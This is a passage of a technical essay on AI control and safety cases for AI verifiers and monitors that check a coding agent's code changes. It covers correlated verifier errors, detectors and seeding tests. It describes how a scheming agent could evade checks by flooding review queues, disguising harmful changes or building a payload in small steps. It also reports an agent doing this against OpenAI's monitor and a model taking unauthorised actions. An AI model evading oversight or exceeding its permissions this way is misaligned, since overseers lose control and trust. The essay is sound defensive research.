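The safest rule is to keep an escalated change out of the product until someone has approved it, even if a long queue delays it. If the company instead lets changes through when reviewers fall behind, it has to count them as passes in the safety case, and an agent could exploit this by submitting many doubtful changes at once.

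### Confident errors outside the tested region

Everything so far assumes that the verifier is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This assumption is least dependable for unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for declining a case. It may be ambiguous, with features of both harmful and harmless changes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A score based on the verifier's own output can often detect ambiguity but may miss novelty.

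A simple classifier illustrates the difference. It calculates a number z from the features of a change and reports 1/(1 + e^−z) as its confidence that the change is harmless. Suppose the most extreme change in its training data has z = 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. A change three times as extreme has z = 6 and a confidence of 99.8%, even though the training data contained nothing like it. The confidence depends on the change's distance from the boundary between harmful and harmless, not on how much training data is nearby.

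Language models can also be confidently wrong. Kotte tested six of them on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they tended to be most overconfident where they made the most errors. Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to a current verifier.

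Accuracy doesn't guarantee a reliable confidence score either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often safety classifiers were wrong with more than 90% confidence on benchmarks kept out of their training. Some of the most accurate classifiers made these errors more often than a better-calibrated rival. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes cases that a confidence threshold can't detect, in which AI judges give a confident verdict despite conflicting evidence.

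Asking the verifier to reconsider may not help much. In one example from Badshah and colleagues, a judge approved the answer that Chad's flag is plain green, and reversed its verdict only after a web search indicated that the flag was Libya's. When they had a judge review its own verdicts without new evidence, the share of questions it could decide on one benchmark rose only from 5% to 7%.

Engineers can test for confident errors by giving the verifier cases from outside the map. For example, they can set the threshold on application code, then plant harmful changes in release scripts or in a programming language the earlier tests didn't include. They then record the share of these changes that the verifier passes without escalating. They can also leave out each region of the map in turn, set the threshold on the others, and check whether the verifier declines harmful changes in the missing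 region.

The result feeds into the earlier formula for untested regions. Let q be the share of harmful changes outside the region that the verifier confidently passes. If people catch all the rest, then

overall miss rate ≤ (1 − u)m + uq.

With a miss rate inside the region (m) of 0.5%, an outside share (u) of 5% and a target of 1%, q can be as high as 10.5%. Engineers could support that limit by testing the verifier on 28 representative harmful changes from outside the region, if it passed none of them. Without the option to decline, the company had to keep u below about 0.5%. But if people miss 10% of the harmful outside changes that reach them, q can be only about 0.6%, and supporting that limit takes roughly 540 such changes.

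A good result for release scripts gives some reason to hope that the verifier will also decline other unfamiliar changes, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how often the verifier will fail to. If engineers know the verifier is untested on some kind of change, the company shouldn't rely on the verifier's confidence there. It can, for example, send all release script changes to a person, whatever the verifier's score. To catch unfamiliar changes that no such rule covers, the company may need a detector separate from the verifier.

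## Relying on several verifiers at once

If nobody knows where a verifier fails, the obvious step is to add a second one that may catch what the first misses. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) calls combining models the standard remedy for the unreliability of a single model, and adds that the gain depends on how different their errors are.

In the running example, the company could merge a change only if two verifiers both pass it. If each misses 10% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% × 10% = 1%, which is what the safety case needs. If the misses have a correlation of ρ and each verifier misses a share m, then

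joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two verifiers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of errors. To reduce that to 1% at the same correlation, each verifier could miss only about 3.1%. In general, if each verifier misses a share m of errors and the correlation is ρ, both miss m² + ρm(1 − m). Dividing by m gives the share of the first verifier's misses that the second also misses, m + ρ(1 − m), which is never below ρ. So at a correlation of 0.3, the second verifier can catch at most 70% of the first one's misses, however good the two are.

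Misses can be correlated even if the verifiers have nothing in common. In the first section's table, the verifier missed 5% of harmful application changes and 30% of harmful release scripts. Suppose a second verifier has the same rates, and the two miss independently within each kind of change. The pair then misses

0.8 × (5%)² + 0.2 × (30%)² = 2.0%,

twice what the overall rates of 10% suggest. A miss by the first verifier makes it more likely that the change was a release script, where the second is weak too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same effect in conventional software, where experiments have shown that separately developed programs can't be assumed to fail independently.

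A second verifier can help, even if its errors aren't independent of the first's, when engineers have tested it on kinds of change they haven't tested the first on. The pair misses a flawed change only if both verifiers miss it, so on any kind of change its miss rate is no higher than the better verifier's. Suppose 80% of flawed changes are in application code and 20% are in release scripts. If tests show that the first verifier misses at most 0.5% of the former and the second misses at most 1% of the latter, the pair misses at most 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.6% overall. This gives no bound for kinds of change that neither verifier was tested on.

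Adding verifiers also adds false alarms. If either of two verifiers can block a change and each blocks 2% of harmless changes, together they could block nearly 400 harmless changes a quarter. A third verifier could bring the total to nearly 600, more than the reviewers can examine. Blocking a change only when at least two of the three verifiers object would cause fewer false alarms, but it would pass any harmful change that two of them missed.

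### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems' blind spots are correlated. Several studies have measured that correlation.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as AI judges on four datasets. To form a panel, they ran one judge several times and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky choices between two answers, the correlation between a judge's repeated errors was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

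That small gain proves little by itself, since extra votes wouldn't help a judge that is wrong more than half the time, even if the votes were independent. The audit's predictions are better evidence. Its predictions of a panel's accuracy on LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence, but only 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict.

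Changing the judge's version seldom helped. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but no step from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically significant difference. A company that upgrades one of its verifiers therefore can't assume that the new version will miss fewer errors.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested stronger judges, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of these three chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using frontier judges from different providers didn't reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between frontier judges and small open models, it averaged only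 0.07.

This can make a weak verifier a more useful partner than a strong one. The three frontier judges were wrong about 8% of the time and the small open models about 34%. With the correlations above, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, while a frontier judge and an open model would both be wrong on about 3.6%. The calculation is rough because each frontier judge made only about 30 errors on the 400 cases. A high error rate also creates a practical problem, since a code verifier that wrongly blocked 34% of harmless changes would send more than 3,300 of them to people each quarter.

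Adding more judges of the same sort soon stops helping. Hossain and colleagues convert n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel had ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than five.

A majority can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guessers would do just as well on four-option questions, so this figure is not a good reason to let any single verifier block a change.

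Using a different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### A different model or a stronger one

A company that can afford only one more verifier has to choose between a more capable model and one that is just different. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) studied this choice with seven small open models. One model answered a question, and a second read the answer without generating any text. Gorbett and Jana measured the probability that the second model assigned to the words of the answer, and treated a low probability as a sign of error.

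The method's score was how often the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the average score was 0.73, compared with about 0.6 for the first model's own uncertainty. On that test, a different second model of the same size as the first did as well as a stronger one. The best result, 0.90, came from two 7-billion-parameter models from different families. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, stronger second models did better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, there was no clear trend.

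Although the models in that best pair were the same size, the second answered 72% of the questions correctly and the first only 56%. Choosing a model from a different family also didn't guarantee that its gaps would be different. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers on TriviaQA, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to the two models lacking the same knowledge. They used models of at most 8 billion parameters and never tested a second model weaker than the first, so their results are a reason to try a different model of similar ability, but not to assume that it will work.

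### When one verifier reads another's verdict

Two verifiers that would otherwise make different mistakes can start to make the same ones if one sees the other's conclusions. In many code-checking systems, a static analyser (a conventional program that examines code without running it) passes notes to an AI auditor, which gives the verdict.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how incorrect notes affect AI code auditors. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others contained a false warning that an existing check was missing. Auditors given false assurances found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real vulnerabilities than auditors given accurate notes on the same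 lines of code, and the drop was statistically significant for five of the eleven configurations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it.

One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false assurances. The likely reason is that a warning prompts the auditor to look for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. When asked to check each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted about three-quarters of each.

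If a second verifier reads the first one's verdict, it becomes less likely to catch the harmful changes that the first wrongly passed, which are the ones the company needs it to catch. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of harmful changes when working alone, and a mistaken pass from the first lowers the second's detection rate by 19 percentage points. The second then misses 29% of the harmful changes that the first missed, so the pair misses 2.9% of all harmful changes, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

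Telling the auditor to be sceptical wasn't a reliable remedy. The best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain on a second set was much smaller and not statistically significant. Checking each note in a separate call, then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model gained 6 points, which could have been chance. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and showed the auditors single functions without the surrounding code, so the effect in a real codebase may differ. The simplest precaution is to have both verifiers judge each change before either sees the other's verdict.

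### Measuring whether two verifiers miss the same things

The RobotCorp safety case, which relies on several automated tools to check the coding agent's work, lists shared blind spots as a defeater. Barrett and colleagues point out that the team assumes its tools are diverse because it selected them for diversity. If the tools all miss the same things, using several catches no more than using one.

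A second defeater is that the coding agent may have helped build the tools. Barrett and colleagues expect such tools to miss the same things, and a scheming agent could arrange this deliberately. They don't count a tool towards diversity if the agent wrote or modified it. The team still has to gather evidence on whether the remaining tools share blind spots, and hasn't said how it will measure this.

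The natural test of whether two verifiers fail independently is to run both on the same planted harmful changes and count those that both miss. Suppose engineers plant 300 changes and each verifier misses 10% of them. On average, there would be about 3 joint misses if the verifiers' misses were independent, and about 11 if they had a correlation of 0.3. Seven or more would be enough to reject independence at the usual 5% level, and a pair with a correlation of 0.3 would produce that many about 93% of the time. Estimating the joint miss rate to within about 20% of its value takes roughly 100 joint misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7%, so engineers would need to plant about 2,700 changes.

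The safety case needs an upper bound on how often both verifiers miss the same harmful change, not the correlation between their misses. Engineers can get this bound by testing the pair as if it were a single verifier. If the pair catches every one of 299 representative harmful changes, its miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whether or not the two verifiers' misses are independent. The second verifier doesn't reduce the number of tests, but it makes passing much more likely. A verifier that misses 2% of harmful changes would pass this test about once in 400 attempts, while two such verifiers whose misses have a correlation of 0.1 would pass about half the time.

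Engineers should test the pair of verifiers exactly as it will run, including any notes one passes to the other, and check each region of the map separately. Hossain and colleagues show why an average correlation isn't enough. They altered the right answers in a dataset so that one vulnerable group of judges failed together. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, even though the average correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

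### A second check that might be perfect

Testing the pair can't support very low miss rates, just as testing one verifier can't. Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so an assessor might believe that it is "possibly perfect", meaning it may have no design fault that could ever cause it to fail.

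Let a be the chance that the complex system fails when the plant needs it, and b the chance that the simple one is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the pair can't fail, so failure requires the complex system to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the whole design and doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. Once a is known, learning that the simple system is imperfect says nothing about whether the complex one will fail this time.

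The chance that both fail is therefore at most a × b. The third step doesn't hold for two ordinary systems, because if one fails, the emergency is more likely to be a hard one.

Assessors must still allow for causes that would defeat both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, a is 1 in 1,000, b is 1 in 100, and the allowance for common causes is 1 in 100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Rushby's slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* use 1 in 1,000 for b. The total then falls only to 1.1 in 100,000, because common causes now account for most of it.

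This approach justifies almost no credit for an AI verifier, because a single observed miss refutes the claim that it is perfect, and AI verifiers miss things regularly. When b is 1, the bound is a, the same as it would be without the second verifier.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement. The second system only has to be "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate below some tiny value ε. If b is now the chance that it isn't, the pair's failure rate is at most

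ε(1 − b) + ab.

This bound is a weighted average of ε and a, so it can't fall below ε when ε is the smaller of the two. The safety case can therefore claim a very low miss rate only if the second verifier already has one. If the code agent submits 10 harmful changes a quarter, a 99% chance of no misses in five years requires ε to be about 1 in 20,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 60,000 planted changes with none missed.

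A safety case can rely more on a small proof checker than on a second AI verifier, because engineers can examine all of the checker's code. Suppose a company requires a proof that each code change keeps a permission check in place, and its AI verifier misses 10% of the changes that would remove the check. If engineers put the chance of a flaw in the proof checker, the surrounding software or the statement to be proved at 2%, the chance that such a change passes both verifiers is at most 10% × 2% = 0.2%, plus an allowance for causes that make both fail together. That figure averages a 98% chance that no such change gets through with a 2% chance that up to 10% do, and a scheming agent that found the flaw could use it repeatedly. The 10% therefore has to come from tests against an agent that is trying to evade the AI verifier.

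Even 2% may be optimistic, given that Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026. If engineers instead put the chance of a flaw at 10%, the bound is still 1% before the allowance for common causes. Two AI verifiers that each miss 10% could reach 1% only if their misses were independent. But the proof checker achieves this bound only for the permission check.

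## Noticing in deployment that the verifier is out of its depth

A verifier that met its target in tests can fall below it in use, for instance when the agent starts doing a new kind of work. The company is unlikely to learn this from the verifier's records, because the log shows a missed harmful change as a pass, just like thousands of harmless ones.

Suppose the agent submits 10 harmful changes a quarter and the verifier's miss rate jumps from 1% to 50%. The verifier would block about 205 changes a quarter instead of 210, since about 200 of its blocks are false alarms either way. False alarms vary by about 14 from quarter to quarter, which would hide the drop. Reviewers would confirm five harmful changes instead of ten, and might conclude that the agent had improved. AI developers face the same risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment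 among the company's methods, so a monitor that began to miss more misaligned behavior could make OpenAI's models look better aligned.

The warning has to come from something other than the verifier. The company can monitor the assumptions behind the safety case, look for unfamiliar changes, plant harmful changes in live work, or have people audit what the verifier passed. Monitoring assumptions usually costs the least and auditing the most.

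### Watching the assumptions

Software can check many assumptions from the company's logs. It can confirm that the verifier's version and instructions are the ones engineers tested, that the agent still can't edit release scripts, and that every merged change has a verdict. Even a small gap in coverage matters. The trade news site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents leaves out less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. In the running example, 0.1% would be 10 changes a quarter, which could include every harmful change if the agent knew where the gap was.

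Other assumptions are uncertain and need an estimate. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a method for combining such estimates. They worked on vehicles controlled by neural networks. Engineers can sometimes prove that such a vehicle will stay safe, but only under assumptions about where it starts, how it moves and how accurate its sensors are. The method has three steps:

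1. Engineers carry out the proof and write down which combination of assumptions it needs.
2. They build one monitor per assumption, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate it on recorded runs, so that assumptions it rates as 80% likely hold about 80% of the time.
3. They combine the estimates with a formula that matches the logic of the proof. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest formula is M₁ × M₂. If either is enough, it is M₁ + M₂ − M₁M₂.

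With estimates of 90% and 80%, and a proof that needs both assumptions, the confidence that the guarantee still applies is 72%.

This figure will be close to the real chance of safety only under certain conditions. The engineers' model has to cover most of the ways the real vehicle can behave safely, breaking the assumptions has to lead to failure most of the time, and the combined estimate has to be well calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average error is at most

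e₁ + e₂ + e₃,

where e₁ is the chance that the vehicle is safe when it behaves in a way the model doesn't cover, e₂ is the chance that it is safe when the model covers its behaviour but the assumptions fail, and e₃ is the average calibration error.

A safety case requires less, because the confidence is a problem only if it is too high. If the proof is sound, the vehicle is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the chance of safety is at least as high as the chance that they hold. The combined figure therefore can't overstate the chance of safety by more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold.

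It can still overstate the assumptions, though. Let x be the product of the two estimates, and suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to d. Neither estimate can be below x, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger. If the assumptions are independent once x is known, and each monitor already captures everything x could reveal about its own assumption, the chance that both hold is at least

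(x − d)².

If x is 90% and d is 5 percentage points, that guarantees only 72%. The proofs of these calibration limits also cover only two assumptions.

The team tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was a car with a weak engine that had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, on a slope sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would jam. Each score below is the chance that a monitor's confidence was higher at a moment when the vehicle would stay safe than at one when it would not, so guessing would score 0.5.

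| Vehicle | First monitor | Second monitor | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The product did better than either monitor, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. It was also overconfident. When the team grouped the estimates into ten bands, confidence in the worst band exceeded the actual rate of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence solved this for the underwater vehicle but barely helped for the car, because one monitor became less conservative where its confidence was highest.

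A company could use part of this method for a code verifier. Its evidence that the verifier works when the assumptions hold is a test result, not a proof. It also can't monitor the assumption that the planted changes resemble the agent's real harmful ones, because it never sees the harmful changes the verifier misses. But it can monitor each of the other assumptions separately and add up the estimated probabilities that they fail. If those are 1%, 5% and 20% for three assumptions, the chance that at least one fails is at most 26%, whether or not the failures are independent.

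Monitors can also check a system's outputs against a written rule. Yang and Wang (2025) did this in *Taming Silent Failures* for an AI that detects pedestrians in simulated driving. Their rule required the AI to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the AI failed the safety requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

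In the two failures it missed, the AI had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against this, but their rule refers to what the object really is, which is information a monitor on the road wouldn't have. The same problem arises when a verifier passes a harmful change with high confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar changes

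A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each new change with the changes engineers used in testing. A language model converts each change into a list of numbers, so that similar changes get similar numbers. The detector then measures the distance from the new change to, say, the tenth-nearest change in the test set, and flags it if the distance is above a threshold. Other detectors estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. Either kind can flag a change even when the verifier's confidence was too high for it to decline.

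These detectors work well for catching shifts in the agent's ordinary work. Suppose engineers set the threshold to flag 2% of familiar changes, which is about 15 of the 770 the agent submits each week. If the agent starts writing 5% of its changes in a new programming language, and the detector flags 60% of those, the number of flags rises to about 38 a week. Since that number normally varies by only about 4, the company would notice within a week.

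They are much less reliable at picking out a few harmful changes that look ordinary. Let a be the share of familiar changes that a detector flags, and let TV be the total variation distance between familiar and harmful changes, as the detector sees them. By the definition of that distance,

share of harmful changes flagged ≤ a + TV.

If a is 2% and TV is 0.1, no detector can flag more than 12% of the harmful changes. An agent can push TV towards zero by making its harmful changes resemble its ordinary work.

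Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no detector of unfamiliar inputs can guarantee better results than guessing unless its designers make assumptions about those inputs. This is because any useful detector has to accept most familiar inputs, and a new kind of input could fall entirely within the set it accepts. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no learning method can solve the detection problem in general, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but that the problem is solvable under some narrower conditions. A safety case that relies on a detector should therefore name the kinds of unfamiliar input that engineers tested the detector on.

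The verifier may still judge an unfamiliar change well. Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. If a stop sign looks unlike those in the training data, it is unclear how far that undermines a guarantee against collisions. The company could send every flagged change to a person, but at 2% that is about 200 a quarter, which would take nearly all the time its reviewers have left after examining the blocked changes. It might learn more by planting faults in copies of the flagged changes and seeing whether the verifier catches them, which would show whether the verifier is actually weak on such changes.

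### Planting harmful changes in live work

Airports have tested their baggage screeners in this way for more than two decades. While a screener is on duty, software adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the software displays a message that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it. Supervisors can estimate how often each screener misses a threat, even though real bombs almost never appear.

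The company can do the same by seeding 30 harmful changes a week among the agent's real ones, and raising an alarm if the verifier misses two or more. If the verifier's true miss rate is m, the chance of an alarm in a given week is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰ − 30m(1 − m)²⁹.

At a miss rate of 1%, this is about 3.6%, or roughly two false alarms a year. The table shows what happens if the miss rate rises and stays at the higher level. The last column applies if the agent submits 10 real harmful changes a quarter.

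| New miss rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average weeks until an alarm | Real harmful changes passed by then, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23% | 4.4 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 45% | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 1.0 | 0.38 |

The company tolerates an average of 0.1 harmful changes getting through each quarter, so even a quickly detected lapse could use up most of that allowance. The company could reduce the damage by holding each week's changes until it has that week's seeding results. At a miss rate of 10%, this would cut the average number of harmful changes that reach customers before the alarm from 0.09 to about 0.02.

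Seeding works only for the kinds of harm that engineers think to plant, and it is weaker when a problem affects only some of the seeds. Suppose six of the 30 seeds are in release scripts, and the miss rate rises to 10% there but stays at 1% elsewhere. The chance of an alarm in a given week is then 20%, compared with 82% if the miss rate rose to 10% everywhere. Engineers could count misses separately for each region, but they would then need more seeds or have to accept more false alarms.

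Seeding also has practical difficulties. The company has to remove every seeded change before it reaches the product, including those the verifier passes. The agent mustn't be able to see which changes are seeds, and the verifier mustn't be able to recognise them by their style. At thirty seeds a week, or 390 a quarter, reviewers would run out of time if they had to examine every seed the verifier blocked as well as the real changes it blocked. To avoid this, the software can withdraw most of the seeds as soon as the verifier gives its verdict, and leave a few in the queue to test the reviewers.

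Three months of seeding also gives the company a new estimate of the miss rate. If the seeds resemble the agent's real harmful changes and the verifier catches all 390, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.8%. If it misses four, about as many as expected at a 1% miss rate, the upper bound is about 2.3%.

### People miss more when harm is rare

Reviewers also need testing, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Experts show the effect too. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a laboratory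 session where half the cases were cancers.

This matters most when reviewers audit changes that the verifier passed. In the first section's table, 90 of the 288 blocked changes were harmful, or nearly one in three, compared with about one in 1,000 of the passed changes. A reviewer who does well on blocked changes could therefore do much worse on passed ones, so the company shouldn't treat success on blocked changes as evidence of success on passed ones.

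Seeding measures how many harmful changes the reviewers catch, and it also helps by making such changes less rare. If the company mixes 50 seeded changes into an audit of 500, reviewers will find something fairly often and may stay more alert. But the measured catch rate is then for reviewers who are used to finding seeds, so the company can't assume they will catch as large a share if it stops seeding.

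It is less clear whether AI verifiers have the same weakness. A model that reads each change separately, with no memory of the others, can't become less accurate after a long run of harmless ones. One that reads hundreds of actions in a single transcript might, and its training or instructions could also bias it toward judging actions harmless. Engineers can test this by giving the verifier the same harmful changes twice, first one at a time and then scattered through long batches of harmless ones. If it misses more in the batches, the cause could be the length of the batches or the rarity of harmful changes, so they should also try batches of the same length with more harmful changes.

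### Auditing passed changes

Audits of real passed changes can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, but a clean result is weak evidence that rare harm is absent, as the earlier example of 212 audited changes showed. Even if the company had the staff to audit 500 passed changes at random and they found no harm, the upper bound on harmful changes would be about 0.6% of passed changes, or nearly 60 a quarter, which is useless when the agent is expected to submit only 10 harmful changes.

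If the verifier had passed all 10, there would still be a 59% chance of a clean audit. The rarity effect weakens the result further, because if reviewers miss 30% of the harmful changes they read, the bound rises from nearly 60 to more than 80. With perfect reviewers, a year of clean audits covering 2,000 changes would lower the bound to about 15 a quarter, but only if neither the agent nor the verifier had changed during that year.

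Audits find more if reviewers know where to look, and users' reactions can guide them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges at OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then looked for anything ChatGPT had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained about the lost data.

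For code changes, similar signs might include emergency fixes, reverted changes and customer complaints. If harm were twice as common among passed changes with such signs, auditing 500 of them would raise the chance of finding at least one of 10 missed harmful changes from 41% to about 64%. But finding no harm in that audit would put no upper limit on harm among the other changes. Complaints also wouldn't reveal a back door that nobody has used yet.

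There is also a limit to how much of this work AI can take over. Sheahan found that more capable judges were better at it. GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's older o3 model, which outperformed o1. But if the company audits its verifier's passes with a similar model, the two may miss the same things. The complaints are useful mainly because the people making them can see the consequences.

### How OpenAI tests its monitors

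OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming to look for weaknesses. The simulated attacks and audits help fill the main gap in recorded incidents, which is harm that nobody noticed.

The same gap affects one of the more encouraging results. OpenAI says its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, plus others they had not reported. Because employees don't rely on the monitor to make these reports, they are a real test of what it misses. But people report only what they notice, and an agent trying to avoid detection would probably hide from them too. Even for noticeable problems, 30 reports with none missed would only support an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate.

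IT Brief UK describes a subtler case for the monitor, in which an agent tried to disguise suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong. The agent then switched to an approach that followed its constraints. OpenAI concluded that its prompt had encouraged this behavior and rewrote the prompt, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. In standard setups the monitor sees the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. A monitor that judged each step separately might well have missed the pattern.

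An outside red team from METR found weaknesses in the monitor within three weeks. This suggests that tests on past incidents and audits of ordinary traffic aren't enough when an agent might be trying to get past the monitor.

### Responding to an alarm

The company should decide before deployment how it will respond to an alarm and who has the authority to act. Yang and Wang describe three options for a system whose monitor detects a violation: bring it to a safe stop, switch to a backup, or continue in a more limited way. For the code agent, these could be suspending all merges, sending every change to human reviewers, or restricting the agent to the kinds of change the verifier still checks well.

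Most alarms may be false. Suppose the verifier's miss rate jumps to 10% about once a year, so the chance of a jump in any given week is roughly 2%. With the seeding rule above, an alarm then has about a 31% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify pausing merges for a day while engineers run another 30 seeds. The chance that the problem is real rises to 91% if the verifier misses at least two again, and falls to 8% otherwise. The second batch has to be as varied as the first, because new seeds in application code would not reveal a weakness in release scripts.

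If the problem is real, the company can respond in four steps.

1. **Stop or narrow the use.** If all the misses are in one kind of change, engineers can remove the agent's permission to make that kind. If they don't know what the misses have in common, they should suspend merging altogether.

2. **Return to human checks.** With only human review, the agent would have to work at about a twentieth of its normal speed. The company should plan for this in advance, because managers who suddenly lose 95% of the agent's output will be under pressure to declare the problem solved.

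3. **Re-examine past verdicts.** A verifier with a miss rate of 10% has about an 18% chance of getting through a week without an alarm, and less than a 1% chance of getting through three. Going back three weeks, or about 2,300 changes, would therefore cover nearly every lapse of that size. A rise to only 3% could easily go unnoticed for most of a quarter. Nobody can read that many changes by hand, so engineers would probably have to run a repaired or different verifier over them and have people examine whatever it flags. If the logs show that the verifier's configuration changed on a particular day, they can start there.

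4. **Revalidate.** Once engineers have repaired the verifier, they need to repeat the original test on at least 299 fresh harmful changes. The agent can get its permissions back one kind of change at a time, as the results come in.

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI followed similar steps with an internal model that could work on open-ended tasks for long periods. During a limited, monitored rollout, the model took actions that users had not authorised and that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI halted access, studied the incidents and wrote new tests based on them. It also improved the model's alignment over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring system before redeploying the model with restrictions. Monitoring exposed a weakness in the tests, which is a good reason to make a first deployment small enough to stop.

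### Changes that call for a new test

Some changes should suspend the old test result immediately, even if no alarm has gone off, because waiting for an alarm would mean relying on the verifier in a configuration nobody has tested.

| What changes | What the company has to do before relying on the verifier again |
|---|---|
| The verifier's model, instructions or confidence threshold | Measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate again in every region |
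| The agent's model, tools or training | Test the verifier on harmful changes made with the new agent |
| What the agent may edit, or the kind of work it does | Test the new kinds of change and estimate the outside share again |
| What the verifier can see | Repeat the tests with only that information |
| Another safeguard that the case relies on | Recalculate the miss rate the case needs, and test again if the existing results don't support it |

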